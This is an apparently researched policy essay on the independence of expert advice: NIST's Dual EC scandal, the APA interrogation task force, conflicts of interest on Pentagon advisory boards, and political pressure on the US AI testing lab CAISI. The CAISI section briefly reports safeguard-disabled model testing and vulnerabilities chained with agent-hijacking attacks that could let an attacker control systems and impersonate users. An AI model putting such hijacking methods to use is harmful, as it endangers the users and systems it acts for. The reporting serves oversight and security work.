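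The outside reviewers agreed that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote that NIST "failed to exercise independent judgment". NIST had no experts in elliptic curves on its staff at the time, and its few cryptographers concentrated on the parts of the standard they understood. In a draft, Kelsey wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" beside a passage on Dual EC and asked for help from someone who really understood it, but the people best able to help worked for the NSA.

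NIST's staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they thought there was a trapdoor in the algorithm. They now believed they should have asked whether to standardize an algorithm that could have one. To answer the original question, NIST had to judge the NSA's honesty, which it had no good way to check. Mathematics alone could show whether a trapdoor was possible, and NIST already knew in 2005 that it was.

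The reviewers disagreed about blame. Ronald Rivest of MIT, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, thought Dual EC "almost certainly" contained a back door, and Felten thought it highly likely. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken it. Vint Cerf of Google thought NIST's staff were probably too hard on themselves. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, called NIST negligent but said he lacked the evidence to decide whether it had been complicit.

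Preneel's caution was reasonable, because the reviewers had only about two months and could not see all the evidence. The NSA, which was under suspicion, controlled some of it because the agency was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST before release. It also sent nobody to the experts' main meeting. But the reviewers could see what NIST should change without knowing who was guilty.

The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its decisions, involve outside researchers more and use open competitions where appropriate. It also said NIST could seek the NSA's advice but must be able to reject it. Among the individual reviewers, Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers and wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether it knew of flaws in any other standard. Lipner wanted NIST to use only constants whose origin it could explain,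 and Preneel wanted a public record of every comment from the NSA. NIST told the reviewers that it now required standards to acknowledge all of the NSA's contributions.

### Has cryptographers' trust returned?

FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) described credibility and neutrality as among NIST's main assets, and the scandal had damaged both. Suspicion spread to work with no known flaw. NIST had recently proposed modifying the winning entry in a competition for a new hash function, a method of producing a short fingerprint of a file. The change would have made the function faster by reducing its security margin. Its designers defended the idea, but after Snowden's disclosures many cryptographers objected, and NIST dropped the proposal in late 2013.

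Open competitions had already produced NIST's best work. NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard through one, and Rivest called it perhaps "the jewel" of the agency's standards. NIST publishes its requirements, anyone can submit a design, and the entrants and other researchers spend years trying to break the designs in public. The NSA can still comment, but to plant a weakness it would have to get it past rival entrants who gain from exposing it.

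In December 2016, NIST invited designs for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and it accepted 69 entries the following year. Outsiders could eliminate designs by breaking them. In early 2022, Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, broke a finalist called Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop. That July, shortly after NIST had kept another design, SIKE, under consideration for a later standard, two researchers in Belgium broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published the first three standards from the contest in August 2024.

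Hundreds of cryptographers gave years of work to NIST's contest, which is good evidence that cryptographers regained some trust in NIST. Adoption of the new standards is weaker evidence, because companies have strong commercial reasons to follow NIST, and some used Dual EC after experts had rejected it. Major browsers now use the main new standard for agreeing on keys, but they combine it with an older method that Bernstein designed, so an attacker has to break both. They do this mostly because the mathematics behind the new standard is recent, but it also means that users do not have to rely on NIST's judgment alone.

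Some distrust remains. In 2022, Bernstein sued NIST for records of the NSA's role in the quantum contest, and he later argued that NIST had overstated the security of one version of the winning design. He had entered the contest, so he had the expertise to find mistakes but also a stake in the outcome. NIST still has to publish its reasoning in enough detail for others to check both his calculations and its own. It has acted on some doubts about its older elliptic curves, which used unexplained starting values from the NSA, by approving additional curves designed by outside cryptographers in 2023. Nobody has found a weakness in the old ones.

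### The psychologists' task force

From 2002, military psychologists advised interrogators at the American prison at Guantánamo Bay. After newspapers reported in late 2004 that the Red Cross considered this a serious breach of medical ethics, the American Psychological Association formed a task force on psychological ethics and national security. It met over one weekend in June 2005.

Six of the nine voting members of the American Psychological Association's 2005 task force on ethics and national security worked for or advised the military or intelligence agencies, and several had direct experience of interrogations. Critics in OpEdNews called the task force "stacked with military intelligence representatives". There was a fair reason to include people with these ties, because most civilian psychologists knew nothing about how interrogations worked. Their jobs also did not make them supporters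 of abuse. The Navy psychologist Michael Gelles, for example, had objected to abusive methods at Guantánamo in 2002. But people with ties to the agencies held a majority of the votes on rules that would govern those agencies' own psychologists.

The task force concluded that psychologists must not take part in torture and must report it, and that they could help keep interrogations "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". The APA's board adopted the guidance within days, without waiting for the council that represents members. The published guidance did not name the task force's members, and a journalist revealed their names a year later. One civilian member, Jean Maria Arrigo, became a critic of the process and shared the group's emails with outsiders.

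The guidance was valuable to the Pentagon. In 2006, the main American associations of psychiatrists and physicians told their members not to take part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon then said it would prefer to use psychologists.

### The Hoffman report

The APA denied for years that it had coordinated its policy with the government. In late 2014, after a book by the journalist James Risen renewed the accusation, the APA hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor at the law firm Sidley Austin, to investigate. The firm's *Independent Review Report to APA* (2015) alleged collusion over the task force and a "secret joint venture" between APA and Pentagon officials in the years afterward.

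Hoffman concluded that the APA's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, had worked with Pentagon officials to keep the guidance loose enough that it restricted military psychologists no more than the Pentagon's own rules already did. According to Hoffman, Behnke and his military contacts later worked together to defeat stricter proposals from APA members. Susan McDaniel, who helped oversee the investigation for the APA, said that collusion had influenced the task force's creation, membership and report (Social Science Space, 2015). Hoffman thought the main motive was to "curry favor" with the Pentagon, which employed many psychologists and had long supported the profession.

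Some headlines missed the limits of his findings. As the article Transcend republished noted, he found no evidence that the APA had colluded with the CIA in forming the task force. He also did not find that APA officials knew about the government's program of brutal interrogations, but he concluded that they had strong reasons to suspect abuse and had avoided finding out more.

Behnke left the APA. In August 2015, its council voted by 156 to 1, with seven abstentions and one recusal, to bar psychologists from national security interrogations (Rhodes, 2015, *APA votes 156-1 to end psychologists' participation in interrogation*). The ban did not cover ordinary police work or advice on general policy for humane questioning. It led the Pentagon to sharply reduce psychologists' work with detainees at Guantánamo at the end of the year.

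Several people Hoffman named rejected his account, and the APA's division for military psychology published a critical response. One of their main objections was that he had misjudged the Pentagon's rules. They said military guidance in 2005 already prohibited abuse, so the task force had not been lax in following it. *In the Immediate Wake of Hoffman's Independent Review* (2020), a study of how psychologists and the public saw the affair, notes that psychologists disagreed about his conclusions.

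Three retired military psychologists, including Morgan Banks and Larry James from the task force, sued Hoffman, his firm and the APA in 2017. They said the report falsely accused them of promoting torture. A trial judge dismissed the case under a local law that protects public debate from weak lawsuits. In 2023, an appeals panel held part of that law invalid. The full court upheld the law in November 2025, as Zuckerman Spaeder's *D.C. High Court Upholds the District's Anti-SLAPP Act* explains. But on May 15, 2026, the panel revived the suit and sent it back for both sides to gather evidence.

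Much now depends on military guidelines for psychologists from March 2005. The panel considered whether a jury could read them as contradicting Hoffman's claims. In a brief supporting the defendants, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) objected that an honest reading of an ambiguous document is not defamation of a public official, even if the reading is wrong. The official must prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it. The panel left open whether the three plaintiffs count as public officials. If they do, a court could reject their defamation claims without deciding whether Hoffman was right, because the case would depend on what he believed.

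### Can open checking repair an ethics code?

Cryptographers could abandon Dual EC without agreeing about the NSA's motives, because a few lines of algebra showed that whoever chose the points could have a secret key, and NIST's standard already contained three other generators. Even so, NIST took six years after the public warning to act, and did so only because of a leak. It then regained trust by letting outsiders try to break its next choices.

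No calculation could show whether the psychologists' guidance was too loose. It allowed psychologists to assist with "legal" interrogations, but what the government considered legal was partly secret. In May 2005, a month before the task force met, Justice Department lawyers had secretly approved waterboarding for the CIA. The guidance therefore also relied on a government standard that outsiders could not inspect. Even with all the facts, psychologists could still have disagreed about whether someone trained to help patients should help to question prisoners.

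Still, outsiders can find some faults in an ethics code by reading it. In 2002, the APA changed its code so that psychologists could follow the law when they could not reconcile it with their ethical duties. Critics called this the "Nuremberg defense", after the Nazi officials who said they had only followed orders, because it seemed to excuse abuse that a government had authorized. In 2010, the APA amended the rule so that nobody could use it to justify violating human rights. The critics had shown how the rule could be misused, whatever the APA had intended, much as Shumow and Ferguson did.

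An association can also draft its standards openly. It can name the members of a task force and their employers, keep people from the affected agency in the minority, publish drafts and give the wider membership time to object. In 2005, these steps would have exposed the imbalance before the board voted. Psychologists could have judged for themselves how much the Pentagon had influenced the guidance, although the steps would not have proved that it was right.

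The 2015 ban made compliance easier to check. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a psychologist is keeping a secret interrogation safe, but they have a better chance of finding out whether psychologists are taking part at all. But a ban also removes insiders who might object to abuse, as Gelles had done.

The APA's ban also barred military psychologists from treating detainees at Guantánamo. In 2018, supporters of changing the policy argued that prisoners were losing care they needed. Opponents replied that prisoners had little reason to trust a psychologist who worked for the military that held them. The APA's council kept the restriction.

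## Who picks the advisers, and what if they profit from the advice?

The makeup of the psychologists' task force gave outsiders a reason to doubt its guidance even before reading it. The Pentagon's appointed boards have a similar weakness, because the officials who receive the advice also choose the advisers. Those officials can fill a board with supporters or with people whose companies could profit from the advice. Since April 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has cleared out the Pentagon's advisory boards and merged its two main technology boards. He has also put Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, whose companies sell to the military, in charge of a study of future weapons.

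### How officials fill a board

The Secretary of Defense approves the members of most Pentagon boards, usually from names suggested by the office that runs the board. JASON could refuse the three people DARPA wanted it to admit in 2002, but an appointed board can't refuse members. An official who wants a particular answer can pick people whose opinions he already knows, without having to tell them what to conclude.

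Packing a board makes its advice less useful to the sponsor as well as to the public, because a board's approval of a weapon is informative only if the board might have rejected it.

Administrations of both parties have recently replaced advisory board members in large numbers. In late 2020, the first Trump administration removed many members of the Defense Business Board and the Defense Policy Board and replaced them with people close to the president, according to Maher (2025), in *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members*. Early in 2021, President Biden's Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, ordered a review of more than 40 boards and removed nearly all their members. His spokesman said the rush of late appointments had worried Austin. But Austin also dismissed people nobody had complained about, and his successor could cite that as a precedent.

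### Why seat people from industry?

The case for industry members is that they know things academics don't. This is especially true of AI, because a few companies train the most capable models and study them for months before anyone outside can use them. A board of only professors could be advising on last year's systems. Someone who has built drones or rockets also knows how long production takes and which sales promises are unrealistic.

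Working for a company does not make someone a bad adviser. Richard Garwin was at IBM when he told President Nixon to stop funding the supersonic airliner. IBM didn't build airliners, so it had little to gain from his answer. But the engineer who knows most about AI-guided drones probably works for a company that sells them, and that company could profit from the engineer's advice.

An agency could invite company engineers to explain the technology and leave the recommendations to people who wouldn't profit from them. The drawback is that an engineer who answers questions for an hour can't catch mistakes the advisers make weeks later.

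### Disclosure, recusal and waivers

Most outside experts on federal committees count as special government employees, and the usual safeguards apply to those who do. They must report their jobs, investments and other financial interests. For most committee members the report is confidential, so the agency's ethics officials can check it but the public can't.

Under a criminal statute, these advisers must recuse themselves, or stay out, when a "particular matter" would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or an employer. Contracts and rules aimed at one industry are particular matters, but broad policy is not. A drone maker's executive would have to stay out of a board's discussion of buying his company's drone, but he could still argue that the military should buy far more drones and fewer crewed aircraft, which might be worth much more to him.

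The ethics regulations loosen this further for advisory committees. A member may work on a matter that affects a whole industry, including the member's employer, as long as the matter does not affect that employer differently from the rest. The exemption covers financial interests that come with the member's job, but not shares the member owns.

Waivers are sensible when only a handful of people understand a subject. But the official who grants one is often the person who wanted the adviser on the board. Anyone can ask for a copy, though outsiders first have to suspect that a waiver exists.

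None of these rules stops an adviser from using what he learns. A member who hears which technologies the Pentagon is worried about can invest with that in mind, and this may be legal as long as he doesn't improperly use secrets or other nonpublic information.

### Richard Perle and the Defense Policy Board

The Defense Policy Board advises the Secretary of Defense on strategy. In 2001, Donald Rumsfeld made Richard Perle its unpaid chairman. Perle had been a Pentagon official under President Reagan and was a leading advocate of war with Iraq. He was also a partner in Trireme, a venture capital firm that invested in security and defense companies.

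In March 2003, newspapers reported that Global Crossing, a bankrupt telecommunications company, had hired Perle to help it win government approval for its sale to investors from Hong Kong and Singapore. The Pentagon and the FBI objected to the sale because the company's fiber-optic network would come under Chinese influence. Perle, who chaired a Pentagon board, was to receive $725,000, including $600,000 that depended on the government approving the sale.

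Perle denied any wrongdoing. He resigned as chairman on March 27, a week after the invasion of Iraq began, saying he did not want the controversy to distract Rumsfeld. He also said he would take no fee for the pending sale and would give any fee for past work to the families of American troops killed or injured in Iraq. Rumsfeld praised him and kept him on the board.

The following day, the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, reported that at least nine of the board's 30 members had links to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defense contracts in 2001 and 2002. That total includes all of the companies' defense contracts, most of which they would have won whatever the board said, and some members' links were minor. Still, the links show how hard it would have been to find a recommendation on military spending in which no member had an interest.

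The Pentagon's inspector general cleared Perle that November, partly because the strictest limits on representing clients before one's own department apply to part-time advisers only after they have served more than 60 days in a year. Perle had served far fewer. The law treats a part-time adviser as having little influence, but Perle's value to Global Crossing came from his title and contacts, which he had from his first day.

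In December 2003, reporters revealed that Boeing had committed $20 million to Trireme. That August, Perle, who was still on the board, had co-written a newspaper article supporting a plan for the Air Force to lease Boeing tanker planes, without mentioning the money. He may well have believed the argument, but readers who later learned of the money could no longer tell whether he did. He left the board in early 2004.

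### A court opens the AI commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop and use AI for its security. Leaders in Congress chose 12 of the 15 members, and the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired the commission, and its members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

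The commission at first met in private and argued that the open-government laws did not cover it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued. In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the commission had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, because Congress had made it an "independent establishment" within the executive branch. The government then argued that an agency under that act could not also be an advisory committee under FACA. In June 2020, McFadden rejected that argument, finding that Congress could impose both sets of duties and had done so. The commission therefore also had to open its meetings and publish its records.

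The commission held a public meeting that July. The records it released included a 2019 slide presentation that treated government surveillance as one of the things helping China's AI industry grow. Outsiders could now see what members had been told and dispute it before the final report came out in March 2021.

That report recommended raising federal spending on AI research outside defense to $32 billion a year by 2026. It also urged the Pentagon to adopt commercial AI much faster. In December 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. The commission did not award that contract, and the Pentagon had been trying to buy cloud services since before the commission existed. But all four companies had people on the commission while competing for the kind of spending it encouraged.

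The commission's openness did not extend to its members' finances. CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and organizations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman, but it found no sign that he had broken any rule. Many people with no such investments shared his concerns about Chinese competition, and his warnings may have been right. But the public read his advice without knowing how much he might gain from it. McFadden's rulings could not change that because they concerned the commission's records, not his.

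### Hegseth clears the boards

In April 2025, after a 45-day review, Hegseth ordered the removal of everyone on the Pentagon's advisory boards except those appointed by the president or Congress. He wrote that "we require fresh thinking to drive bold changes". A department statement added that the changes would support new priorities and use resources efficiently (Druker, 2025, *Hegseth dismisses Pentagon advisory committees*). The deputy secretary could keep individual members if national security required it. Offices had 30 days to propose new members for Hegseth's approval.

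Hegseth dismissed every member covered by the order at once, whatever advice they had given, and did not say which advice had been stale. A new secretary has a fair claim to new advisers, and long-serving members can become attached to old programs, but dismissing everyone may have taught the new members that their seats depend on his priorities.

In January 2026, Hegseth merged the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board into the Science, Technology and Innovation Board (STIB). The Defense Science Board dated from 1956 and advised on weapons and military research. The Pentagon had added the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to bring in ideas from Silicon Valley, with Schmidt as its first chairman. The Department of War said in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) that the merger would end an era of "indecisive overlapping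 groups" that delayed results.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the board would bring together the best scientists and the most innovative business leaders and give "clear answers, not more bureaucracy", as MeriTalk reported. One of its two permanent subcommittees looks for new military concepts and capabilities, and the other studies how the department can adopt commercial technology and practices.

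The Pentagon also wanted a single source of advice instead of "competing recommendations". That would save officials time and could avoid duplicated work. But competing recommendations are useful when experts disagree, as the separate reviews of NIST's standards were. A secretary with one board would have to ask JASON or the National Academies for a second opinion.

The Department of War has announced 33 appointments to the STIB in two rounds. The official list shows doctorates for 15 members and military ranks for eight retired officers. Many plainly know the field. Victoria Coleman and Steven Walker both ran DARPA, and Michael Anastasio directed the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories. James Geurts and Bruce Jette were in charge of buying equipment for the Navy and the Army.

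Several held senior posts in President Trump's first administration, among them Christopher Miller, acting Secretary of Defense; David Norquist, deputy secretary, who later ran a trade association for defense companies; and Kelvin Droegemeier, Trump's science adviser. This is some evidence of political selection, but it isn't strong, because former officials are obvious candidates for such a board and Coleman was also the Air Force's chief scientist under Biden.

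Business interests are harder to judge from the announcement, which lists names, ranks and degrees but no employers. Shaun Maguire, for example, is a venture capitalist who led Sequoia Capital's investment in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The department said it had picked the new members for their "disruptive mindset and commitment to the American warfighter". Outsiders can't easily check a person's mindset, and this standard might exclude people who think the military needs less disruption.

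Congress assigned the board its first subjects, including the missile test site at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and the security of the Pentagon's software. These subjects are technical and fairly narrow, so they may not reveal much about whether the members will contradict Hegseth.

### Fewer panels and fewer open meetings

Civilian agencies have made deeper cuts. *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a *Scientific American* analysis first published by *Nature* in April 2026, found that the administration had closed more than 100 science advisory committees after a February 2025 executive order.

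| Agency | Committees closed in 2025 | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 77, more than a quarter of the total | 91 open to the public, against an average of 255 in the previous ten years |
| National Science Foundation | 14 of 52 | |
| NASA | 6 of 11 | 10 held, against an average of 35 |
| Energy | 6, later merged into one | |

The order's stated aims were to reduce waste and promote freedom and innovation. A White House spokesman said that a "glut of redundant, taxpayer-funded advisory committees" had done little to inform policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some scientists agreed that a few panels were no longer needed. Carrie Wolinetz, who used to manage several for the National Institutes of Health, thought it wise to check regularly whether each one justified its cost. But she objected that closing so many removed a way for the public to see and question how agencies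 make decisions.

Officials also changed who sat on panels that survived. In June 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., fired all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines, saying they had conflicts of interest and approved whatever the drug industry wanted. Medical organizations replied that several of his new members had long promoted doubts about vaccines, as he had, and critics accused him of packing the committee. The old members' conflicts of interest, if they existed, would not justify doing that.

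After the American Academy of Pediatrics sued over the vaccine committee, a federal judge temporarily blocked Kennedy's appointments in March 2026 because they probably violated FACA's requirement that advisory panels be fairly balanced. The law does not define balance, so the ruling matters to anyone who wants to challenge a packed board. The health department then rewrote the committee's charter to broaden its scope and put more emphasis on vaccine risks.

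In April 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose a panel of five researchers who doubted the scientific consensus on climate change to review the evidence. The department did not apply the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) to the panel or announce it, and the panel met in private. Two advocacy groups sued under FACA, and in January 2026 a court ruled in their favor. Emails disclosed in the lawsuit showed that the department's own reviewers had called the panel's findings "misleading" before publication.

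Some dismissed advisers have kept working without a sponsor. After the Commerce Department closed the Census Bureau's scientific committee in March 2025, its members formed an independent version and published their recommendations. They can now speak freely, but the bureau doesn't have to listen to them or show them unpublished data. Losing access would be much worse for advisers on secret weapons.

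### Project Meridian

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the weapons and technologies the military will need in future wars. His memo lists AI, autonomy, robotics, directed-energy weapons (such as lasers) and biotechnology as the fields that will change war. The study's leaders are Musk; Luckey, who co-founded the weapons company Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House who sat on the Defense Policy Board in Perle's time. Their findings are due on January 28, 2027, as a public report with a classified annex (Stanciuc, 2026, *Project Meridian*).

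Both businessmen's companies already depend on the Pentagon for a good deal of work. *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026) notes that SpaceX launches the Pentagon's satellites and that Anduril sells it jammers, interceptors, rocket motors and uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside piloted ones. Hegseth said the study would not produce new strategies or policies but would identify "capabilities we must master". This sharpens the conflict of interest, because a list of weapons to develop could closely resemble Anduril's catalogue, while a strategy paper might help the company only indirectly.

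The Pentagon defends the choice by arguing that the United States has inventors and business leaders its enemies lack. Hegseth called them "big thinkers and doers". SpaceX has made launches much cheaper, and few professors could say as much as Musk or Luckey about how to build hardware quickly. That is a reason to hear from them, but not to have them lead the study, or to have them lead it without someone of comparable standing who has no contracts.

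Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, wrote that Hegseth was inviting conflicts of interest. NPR's McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, pointed out that Musk's and Luckey's companies could benefit from recommendations on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon told NPR that MITRE is responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applies safeguards against conflicts of interest. MITRE, which also manages JASON, will write the final report. Neither man's company answered NPR's questions about conflicts, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026).

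MITRE's role is a real safeguard because it is a nonprofit that makes no weapons. But it depends on federal contracts, and to correct bad advice its analysts would have to tell Musk and Luckey, two of the country's most powerful contractors, that they were wrong, after the Secretary of Defense had publicly chosen them. The Pentagon did not say whether the two men are special government employees or contractors. If they are employees, the criminal conflict-of-interest law applies, though a study of all future warfare may be too broad to count as a "particular matter". If they are contractors, that law generally doesn't apply, and the public has to rely on MITRE.

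Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, sued on November 2. In their *Complaint* (2026), they argue that Meridian is an advisory committee under FACA but has no charter, open meetings or balanced membership. They say it had already met at least twice and that other members also have financial stakes or favor aggressive military action. They want the court to stop Meridian's work until it complies with FACA, and to bar the Pentagon from acting on any recommendations made in the meantime.

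The case will probably depend on who created and runs the project. In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), Scott Amey of POGO said that the Pentagon was trying to present the project as "some kind of contractor-like service", which was not how Hegseth's memo described it. In the food safety and benzene cases, the D.C. Circuit exempted panels whose members a contractor had selected. Hegseth commissioned Meridian himself and announced its leaders in a speech, which looks more like Wright's climate group. But MITRE controls the final report, which gives the Pentagon an argument that the climate group's sponsors didn't have.

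Unless a judge acts early, Hegseth could have the study's recommendations before a court decides whether he was allowed to ask for them this way. The government normally has 60 days to answer a lawsuit, and the study is due less than three months after the groups filed theirs.

### From the Pentagon to the AI companies

Officials also move from government to AI companies. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Secretary of the Army two months earlier, to advise its government and business partners on using AI for national security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had directed the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quotes Gwanhoo Lee of American University, who sees a "trend" of hiring important officials to strengthen the company's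 business with the government. Anthropic also set up a national security advisory council in August 2025 that included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting Secretary of Defense.

The companies gain people who know what the military needs, how it buys things, and perhaps where it should not use AI. Driscoll said he wanted to help put the technology to work "responsibly". But officials who hope for such a job may go easy on a future employer while they are still in office. Nothing suggests that Driscoll did. He left after reported clashes with Hegseth, and many people with no stake in OpenAI shared his reasons for pushing the Army toward commercial software.

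Federal law bars former senior officials from lobbying their old department for at least a year, but it lets them advise a company behind the scenes as soon as they leave office. In June 2025, the Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's product chief and the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir. An Army officer deciding whether an AI system is ready for use may now get advice from a fellow officer who works for one of its makers, and hear the company's case from a former head of the Army.

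## How independent are government AI testing bodies?

An Army officer who doubts a company's claims about its AI model could consult CAISI, a US government laboratory that has nothing to sell and may have tested the model. CAISI needs companies' permission to test their models, but in 2026 the administration put more pressure on it than the companies did, reportedly ordering it to stop publishing its evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute is also part of the government and works with security agencies, but it has continued to publish tests of American models.

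### What CAISI does

The Commerce Department set up CAISI within NIST in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. It tests frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, for abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. It also tests their safeguards, the training and filters meant to make them refuse dangerous requests.

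In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center CAISI and changed its emphasis. He complained that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Those two jobs can conflict, because a frank report on an American model may drive customers away from its developer.

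CAISI can't require developers to share their models. They do so voluntarily, under agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in August 2024. Microsoft has signed one too. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's work with the American and British testers partly as a way to "build public trust and confidence" in AI. Testing can build that trust only if the public believes the testers, so the companies have a commercial interest in CAISI's credibility.

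With a company's help, CAISI can run tests that outsiders can't. For a report in July 2026, it used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do if they didn't refuse. A company that disliked the results could withhold its next model, which gives CAISI a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

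This cooperation has exposed real faults. In 2025, the news site CyberScoop reported OpenAI's account of two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, found through its work with NIST. OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but researchers then combined them with a known way of hijacking AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. The combination could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

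CAISI's published evaluations let outsiders check developers' claims about their own models. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Z.ai said its coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of software engineering. But it also found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried on it succeeded.

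### What changed in 2026

The year's upheaval began when the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director and then changed its mind. On April 23, Mitchell reported that the department had chosen Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, later described this as hiring a director and firing him within days.

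The department gave no reason beyond wanting to go in a different direction. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. The timing makes a political motive plausible. Burns would also have been testing his former employers' products, which is a fair concern, but his work history was public when the department picked him. Fall was well qualified. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research.

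Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other partners, according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. The order also tells the Treasury Secretary, the director of the NSA, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking ability. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models.) None of these three officials runs CAISI. They also set the threshold above which the order covers a model, and the NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

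A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to keep testing models for the government. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some people in the administration reportedly thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

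Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and wanted the two agencies to work together. He was more concerned with competition than independence. He argued that open findings help American researchers and developers, and that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. His office made the letter public four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

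Fall resigned in July, after about three months. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure but did not explain it. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI, so the center had no leader of its own just as the White House was relying on it more to judge which models had dangerous new abilities.

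The government finished its framework for reviewing models by the August 1 deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials would not say whether they planned to publish it, and that the leading companies had not seen the details before a briefing. The public therefore could not tell what a model had to do to pass. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers had complained that the administration's AI strategy was "ad-hoc".

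At the end of August, Wang (2026) reported in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* that the Commerce Department had removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. Such policies are supposed to stop officials from altering or suppressing research. The department made the change after its Census Bureau issued a report tied to a Trump-aligned think tank. Nothing suggests that officials had CAISI in mind. But NIST, which houses CAISI, belongs to the same department, so CAISI's staff may have lost a rule they could have cited if an official asked them to soften a finding.

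On November 8, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. Some critics feared that officials would change or play down findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions, but said that Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) and asked his science council, PCAST, for a report on the risks.

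The report does not show that anyone in the White House has changed a CAISI finding, but an informal arrangement makes this harder to check. A formal transfer would normally leave a document showing who could overrule whom, and Congress could ask about it. Outsiders may also find it harder to get records from the White House, since the Freedom of Information Act does not cover staff whose only job is to advise the president.

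### What has CAISI published since June?

NIST lists several CAISI publications since the reported order, including three evaluations of AI models. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Whose model |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China |
| July 23 | Assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability, with the UK institute | Moonshot AI, China |
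| After August 14 | Evaluation of GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China |
| October 16 | Advice on AI incidents, with the NSA and CISA | None |
| November 24 | Draft guidance on evaluation methods | None |

All three evaluations are of Chinese models, but reports on American models seem to have stopped well before the June order. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking that November and DeepSeek V4 in May 2026 were also of Chinese models. The last report on NIST's list devoted to an American model appears to be a joint test of OpenAI's o1 with the British institute in December 2024.

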